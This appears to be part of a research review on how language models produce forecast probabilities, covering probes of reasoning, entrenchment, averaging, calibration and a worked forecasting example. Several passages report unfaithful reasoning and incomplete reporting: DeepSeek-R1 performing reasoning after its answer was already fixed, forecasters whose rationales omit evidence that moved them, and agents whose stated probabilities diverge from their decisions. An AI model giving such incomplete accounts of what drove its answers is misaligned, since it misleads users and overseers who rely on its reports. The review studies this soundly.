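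Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split between tasks in much larger reasoning models. They tracked DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 522 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test. On 215 of them (41%), a probe gave the model's final answer a probability of at least 90% from the start of the reasoning to the end. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave the final answer over 90% before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

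On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, the probe could generally decode the answer only gradually, at about the same pace as it emerged in the text. Some MMLU questions also required reasoning. On one, the probe's leading answer was at first the correct one for Python 2, then changed when the model identified the question as being about Python 3.

Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization made up 2.0% of the reasoning in the 215 cases and 4.5% in the rest. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that considering alternatives and backtracking contributed most to calibration. When a model writes "wait" and tries another option, it is more likely to be uncertain than to be imitating uncertainty.

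However, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) show in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe may pick up the option a model is about to name rather than the one it will choose. They tested a probe on artificial reasoning problems, just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option. The probe identified that option 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance.

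This probably doesn't explain the MMLU result. When Han and colleagues tested a reasoning model on MMLU with a probe that read all the text so far, the probe predicted the final answer more accurately than the next option the model would name. Their artificial problems are a better example of reasoning that matters. Qwen3.5-4B got 98.7% of them right, but the probe could not predict its answers before the model started writing.

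### Forecasts and stated confidence

The one study that tested forecasters suggests that a forecast is more like a recall question than a hard science question. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examined models that the company Eternis had trained to forecast. The models read news articles, reasoned, and gave a short answer with a confidence level. When the researchers made the larger model answer immediately, they could largely recover the answer and confidence it would have given after reasoning. Reasoning helped it choose between candidate answers, but the gain in accuracy was small and its confidence hardly depended on the reasoning.

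If this holds for other forecasters, asking for reasons first will often produce much the same number as asking for the number alone. It may not hold, because these models were trained on many practice forecasts and were given the relevant articles. A general model without articles might depend more on the facts it recalls as it writes. The result also concerns the reasons a model writes by default, so reasons that someone makes it consider could still change the number.

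Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning changed when the evidence did. They removed articles from the prompt and had a smaller forecaster predict again. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not change to match. When they added fabricated evidence, the model failed to disclose its influence only 2.9% of the time. Someone reading these rationales would therefore catch most of the fabricated evidence that the model relied on, but could miss how much a forecast depended on one genuine article.

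*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines where a model's stated confidence comes from. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence without writing any reasons. They copied the model's activations at the token just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence one. The model then stated lower confidence, although the question and answer were unchanged. This suggests that the model evaluates an answer as it finishes writing it, then retrieves that evaluation when it states the number. Reasons written between the answer and the number would come after that evaluation, so they might have little effect on the number. The main experiments did not test this because they left out written reasoning.

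### Entrenchment during reasoning

Even when reasoning changes the model's probability, it may only push that probability further toward the side the model already favored. A positive Martingale Score, the slope introduced earlier, is a sign of this.

He and colleagues calculated the score for six models on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Others came from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite arguments against their opinions, and the rest asked whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. The models reasoned step by step, and GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a probability before the first step and after each one. Scores were positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. The table gives the average over the six models.

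| Extra instruction | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Consider that you may be wrong | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue only for your existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

On forecasting questions, the average over all three rows is 0.037 per step of reasoning. Suppose a model starts at 0.40 on one question and 0.60 on another. If the gap between them grows by 3.7% at each step, it will go from 0.20 to 0.29 after ten steps, and the probabilities will be about 0.36 and 0.64. If the original probabilities were exactly right, this drift adds only 0.002 to the Brier score. For starting points of 0.20 and 0.80, it adds 0.017, as large as many of the gains from better prompts.

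Asking models to consider that they might be wrong seems to help on forecasting questions, but nearly all of the improvement came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The average for the other five models fell only from 0.022 to 0.021. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides worked better. Of the 18 forecasting scores from these debates, 12 were below zero and none differed significantly from zero.

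He and colleagues found that setups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse (higher) Brier scores. On forecasting questions with step-by-step reasoning, their fitted line rises from a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always saying 0.50, to above 0.25 by the time the Martingale Score reaches 0.04. The link remained after they adjusted for the choice of model or prompt, but it is a correlation across a few dozen setups, and they could not establish it for paper acceptance. Although reasoning can entrench a belief, it also moved probabilities slightly closer to the truth on average.

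The way He and colleagues measured beliefs is a bigger problem. They asked GPT-4o to judge, as an independent observer, how likely the outcome was. The score therefore measures how the reasoning changed GPT-4o's estimate, which may differ from how it changed the model's own number. One result in the table also looks wrong for a measure of entrenchment. Telling models to argue only for their existing belief should have raised the score on paper acceptance, but the average fell to about zero, and three of the six models had negative scores.

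A model can also get a positive Martingale Score because its initial probabilities were too close to 0.5. Suppose it assigns 0.60 to events that happen 70% of the time and 0.40 to events that happen 30% of the time, and reasoning moves these numbers to 0.70 and 0.30. The Martingale Score is then 1, far higher than any in the table, but the expected Brier score improves from 0.22 to 0.21.

### Valid reasons and accurate forecasts

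If written reasons drive a forecast, better reasons should accompany better forecasts. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that had already resolved, giving models only the articles available on an earlier date. In some settings, the model also had to build a causal graph, a diagram of the events it predicted would lead to the outcome. Other AI agents built a reference graph with hindsight. The researchers then checked how many of the five most important events in the reference graph appeared in the forecaster's graph, and how many of the forecaster's sources were relevant.

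The table covers 525 forecasts by six models and excludes questions whose answers might have been in the training data. Without a search or a graph, the models got 58.7% right.

| Setting | Share right | Key events found, right / wrong forecasts | Relevant sources, right / wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 56.6% | 5.1% / 4.7% | – |
| Search only | 68.8% | – | 63.7% / 61.5% |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 10.8% / 8.0% | 62.6% / 48.0% |

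Searching for articles helped much more than laying out causes in a graph. Without a search, right and wrong forecasts had almost equally poor graphs. When models did both, right forecasts had noticeably better sources and slightly better graphs than wrong ones, but accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with a search alone. That difference could be chance, since the models all answered questions from the same set of 120. Chi and colleagues conclude that models can find relevant evidence and still fail to turn it into a calibrated probability.

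The modest link between good reasons and right answers may be partly an artefact, because the reference graph explains the actual outcome. If a government fell, the graph will contain the scandals and defections that brought it down, and a model that predicted the fall will probably have listed more of them than one that predicted survival. The right forecast would then appear better reasoned even if both models had weighed the evidence equally well. The reference graphs also contain errors, as human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked. Some of the key events also happened after the date of the forecast, so even careful reasoning could not have reliably identified them.

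## How to ask an AI system for a probability

### Averaging separate forecasts

Since a model's probability may depend little on the reasons it gives, a user can ask for several forecasts, each in a new conversation, and average them. Alur, Stadie and colleagues tested this in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) with a system that searches the news before it forecasts. On a set of ForecastBench questions, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, the average of ten had 0.1140, and the median had 0.1138.

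Averaging can improve the expected score by at most the variance between runs, as the earlier calculation showed. An improvement of 0.0042 from ten runs implies a variance of about 0.0047, or a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. Unlimited runs would therefore improve the score by about 0.0047, and five runs would achieve 80% of that.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with news search improved the score from 0.152 to 0.142, where lower is better. The gain was smaller in *CHAIN* (2026), where averaging five forecasts from DeepSeek-V3 improved the score from 0.235 to 0.231. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed typically varied by only about 2 percentage points between runs, so averaging could improve the score by about 0.0004.

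Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the runs share, which is a reason to use more than one model. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from each, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used four models. Leaving out Grok 4 reduced accuracy the most, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own, because its forecasts were less correlated with the others. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so they probably overstate its advantage.

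### Correcting the numbers on past questions

If a system has been too cautious or too bold in the past, a formula can adjust its new forecasts. The most common is Platt scaling, which in one version changes a probability $p$ to $\hat p$ by

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b.$$

Values of $a$ above 1 move forecasts away from 0.5, and values between 0 and 1 move them towards it. The parameter $b$ shifts all forecasts up or down. With $b=0$, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.81 if $a=\sqrt3$ and 0.60 if $a=0.5$. Researchers usually fit $a$ and $b$ to questions with known outcomes, but Alur and colleagues used $a=\sqrt3$, which other researchers had proposed.

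The table compares the Brier scores of averaging and Platt scaling in their study, Yuan and colleagues' study, and *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Single forecast | Average | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.118 | 0.114 (10 runs) | 0.108 |
| GPT-5.1 with search | 0.152 | 0.142 (10 runs) | 0.154 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.143 (3 runs) | 0.129 |
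| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.151 (10 runs) | 0.139 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.143 (10 runs) | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.169 (10 runs) | 0.151 |

Alur and colleagues corrected the average of ten runs, so their last column shows the combined effect of averaging and correction. Dai and colleagues corrected single forecasts.

Averaging helped in every row. Platt scaling often helped more, but it made GPT-5.1 slightly worse. The right correction depends on the system. Alur and colleagues found that their system's forecasts were too cautious, while the models Dai and colleagues tested were overconfident, so pushing those models' forecasts further from 0.5 would probably have made them worse.

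A correction may also fail on a new kind of question. Dai and colleagues fitted theirs to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. When they applied it to 3,208 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi, Qwen3-32B's Brier score worsened from 0.238 to 0.251 and its ECE from 0.097 to 0.148. One likely reason is that the correction reflected how often events happened in the first set, which was different on Kalshi.

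Platt scaling with a positive $a$ can't improve discrimination, because it keeps the forecasts in the same order. Averaging can improve it, and raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC from 0.661 to 0.700.

### Keeping track of evidence on both sides

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested something close to a list of pros, cons and unknowns. A model searched for information in up to ten steps. At each step it updated a record of its probability, the evidence for and against, and the questions still open. Murphy compared this system with the same system without the record, averaging five runs of each. The Brier scores below, converted from Murphy's scale, are for 200 questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

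| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

The record clearly helped the two Gemini models, while the difference for GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. On questions generated from datasets, the record had little effect on any of the models.

These gains may not come from weighing reasons better. The prompts included the crowd's current forecast, which alone would have scored about 0.034. Without the record, all three models scored worse than that forecast. For the Gemini models, the record cut the variation between runs from about 10 percentage points to 3, so it may have helped mainly by keeping their forecasts close to the crowd's. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the open questions from that of the evidence for and against.

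Murphy also tried a more formal method on 80 questions. A model rated how typical each piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and software combined the ratings using Bayes' rule. The best version scored 0.117, which was worse than the 0.088 the model scored when it updated its own probability. Bayesian prompts had also made forecasts worse in earlier experiments.

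### Training a model on forecasts

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to reason about a future event, give a short answer and state its confidence. They used another model to turn news articles into about 52,000 practice questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date.

Their reward is the one Damani and colleagues used, plus an extra point for a right answer. The model still earns the most on average by reporting its confidence honestly, but the extra point gives it more reason to guess when it is unlikely to be right. With Damani and colleagues' reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns an average of 0.01, hardly more than answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The extra point raises this to 0.11. The model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time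 when trained without the extra point and about 4% of the time when trained with it.

In a smaller training run with 20,000 open-ended questions, the share of correct answers on new questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%. The researchers' version of the Brier score, where higher is better and an answer given with zero confidence always scores 0, rose from −0.009 to 0.086.

Dai and colleagues later tested the finished model, OpenForecaster-8B, on yes-or-no questions.

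| Model | Brier, main test | ECE, main test | Brier, Kalshi | ECE, Kalshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B with Platt scaling | 0.151 | 0.094 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.093 |

Training greatly improved both measures on the main test, although Platt scaling achieved a slightly better Brier score with far less computation. Combining the two methods lowered the Brier score to 0.141. Training had the advantage that its gains carried over to Kalshi. That doesn't always happen, since a forecasting model that another team trained from Qwen3-32B did worse on Kalshi than Qwen3-32B itself.

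### Comparing the number with the model's decisions

A stated probability is more useful if it reflects what the model would do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave four models information about patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The study covered four medical tasks, with 200 cases each.

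If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about a patient, its diagnosis should not help predict who is ill once the probability is known. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If a larger share of the first group turns out to have it, the diagnoses contained information that the probability left out.

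All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Recalibrating the probabilities did not fix the problem.

Random variation could explain part of this. If the stated number changes from run to run, a decision made in another conversation provides a second reading of the same evidence. It would then improve the prediction even if the number and the decision came from the same underlying estimate. In that case, averaging several stated numbers might narrow the gap.

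The researchers also checked whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one. Yamin and colleagues point out that passing both tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting. The results suggest treating the number as an informative but incomplete summary. When a decision depends on it, the user can separately ask the model what it would do and look into any mismatch.

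### How reasons affect the reader

A good rationale might make people trust a forecast more without improving their accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a study in which AI help improved people's forecasts even when the researchers prompted the assistant to be overconfident.

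These results show that AI help can be useful, but they don't show what the reasons contributed, because people might have benefited from the assistant's facts or its numbers. A better test would show everyone the same number, give only some people the rationale, and measure how far they moved towards the number and how accurate they became.

Rationales can make forecasts worse when another language model reads them. Alur and colleagues had a model read ten forecasts with their reasoning and pick the best one. Its choices scored 0.1191 (lower is better), worse than the plain average's 0.1140. A model that wrote its own forecast after reading the ten scored 0.1168. Both models gave too much weight to unusual opinions. Another version beat the average, scoring 0.1125, by searching for facts to settle disagreements and changing the average only when it was highly confident.

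Yuan and colleagues trained a model to compare forecasts and reasoning across related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. This improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% without the reasoning. Dai and colleagues found almost no benefit from adding a rationale to their correction model, which considered each question separately. Reasons may be more useful for finding contradictions between forecasts than for judging a single forecast.

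### A worked example

Suppose that on 1 January a user wants to know whether a prime minister will leave office by 30 June. The user first writes down what counts as leaving, then asks a model for a probability without reasons and gets 0.35. The user records this number but leaves it out of later prompts so that it can't anchor the model's answers.

The user then starts five new conversations with three different models. In each, the user asks for a base rate, reasons on both sides, the most important missing information and, last, the probability that the prime minister will leave. The answers might look like these invented examples.

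| Model | Base rate | Reason for leaving | Reason for staying | Unknown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% of half-years | A coalition partner may quit | The partner would lose seats in an election | What the partner's members want | 0.22 |
| A | 15% of half-years | Poor polls | No obvious successor | Whether a rival has support | 0.15 |
| B | 25% under small majorities | A close budget vote in March | Similar budgets have passed | How three independents will vote | 0.35 |
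| B | 15% of half-years | A corruption inquiry | Inquiries usually take years | When the inquiry will report | 0.20 |
| C | 25% under small majorities | A close budget vote in March | The party fears an election | How three independents will vote | 0.28 |

The average is 0.24. The user shouldn't replace it with the number from the most persuasive rationale. But two answers depend on how the independents will vote, so it is worth checking whether they have announced their intentions. If they have, the user can add those intentions to the prompt and run all five forecasts again.

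The user has no past results for this procedure, so it is too early to apply a statistical correction. Platt scaling would change 0.24 to 0.12 with $a=\sqrt3$ or to 0.36 with $a=0.5$, and there is no evidence yet about which is better.

The steps differ in how well researchers have tested them on language models.

| Step | Evidence from language models | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first number out of later prompts | No direct test of a model's own number | Extrapolated from experiments in which someone else supplied the number |
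| Start from a base rate | Direct but only suggestive | Part of training that improved forecasts |
| Give reasons on both sides | Direct but weak, with small or inconsistent gains | Mixed results |
| List unknowns | Tested only as part of Murphy's record | Less overconfidence in two experiments |
| Average separate runs | Direct, with consistent gains | Averaging one person's guesses helps a little |
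| Use several models | Direct, from one small study | Averaging different people's guesses helps more |
| Correct the numbers statistically | Direct, with large gains and some failures | Also improved superforecasters' scores |

A survey of people who built forecasting bots further supports the base-rate step to some extent. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 40% of the top 15 prize winners calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. But better developers may simply be more likely to calculate base rates rigorously.

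The user saves the question, the date, the models, the prompts, all the replies, the first number (0.35) and the average (0.24). If the prime minister stays, the first number scores 0.1225 and the average scores 0.0576. If the prime minister leaves, they score 0.4225 and 0.5776. The average has the better expected score if the true chance of the prime minister leaving is below 0.295, halfway between the two numbers, but one outcome can't show whether it is.

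A real improvement takes many questions to detect. Suppose that the averaged number is always 0.24 and exactly right, and that the first number is always 0.35. The average improvement in squared error is 0.11², or about 0.012, but the difference on each question varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.094. The user would need about 470 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.
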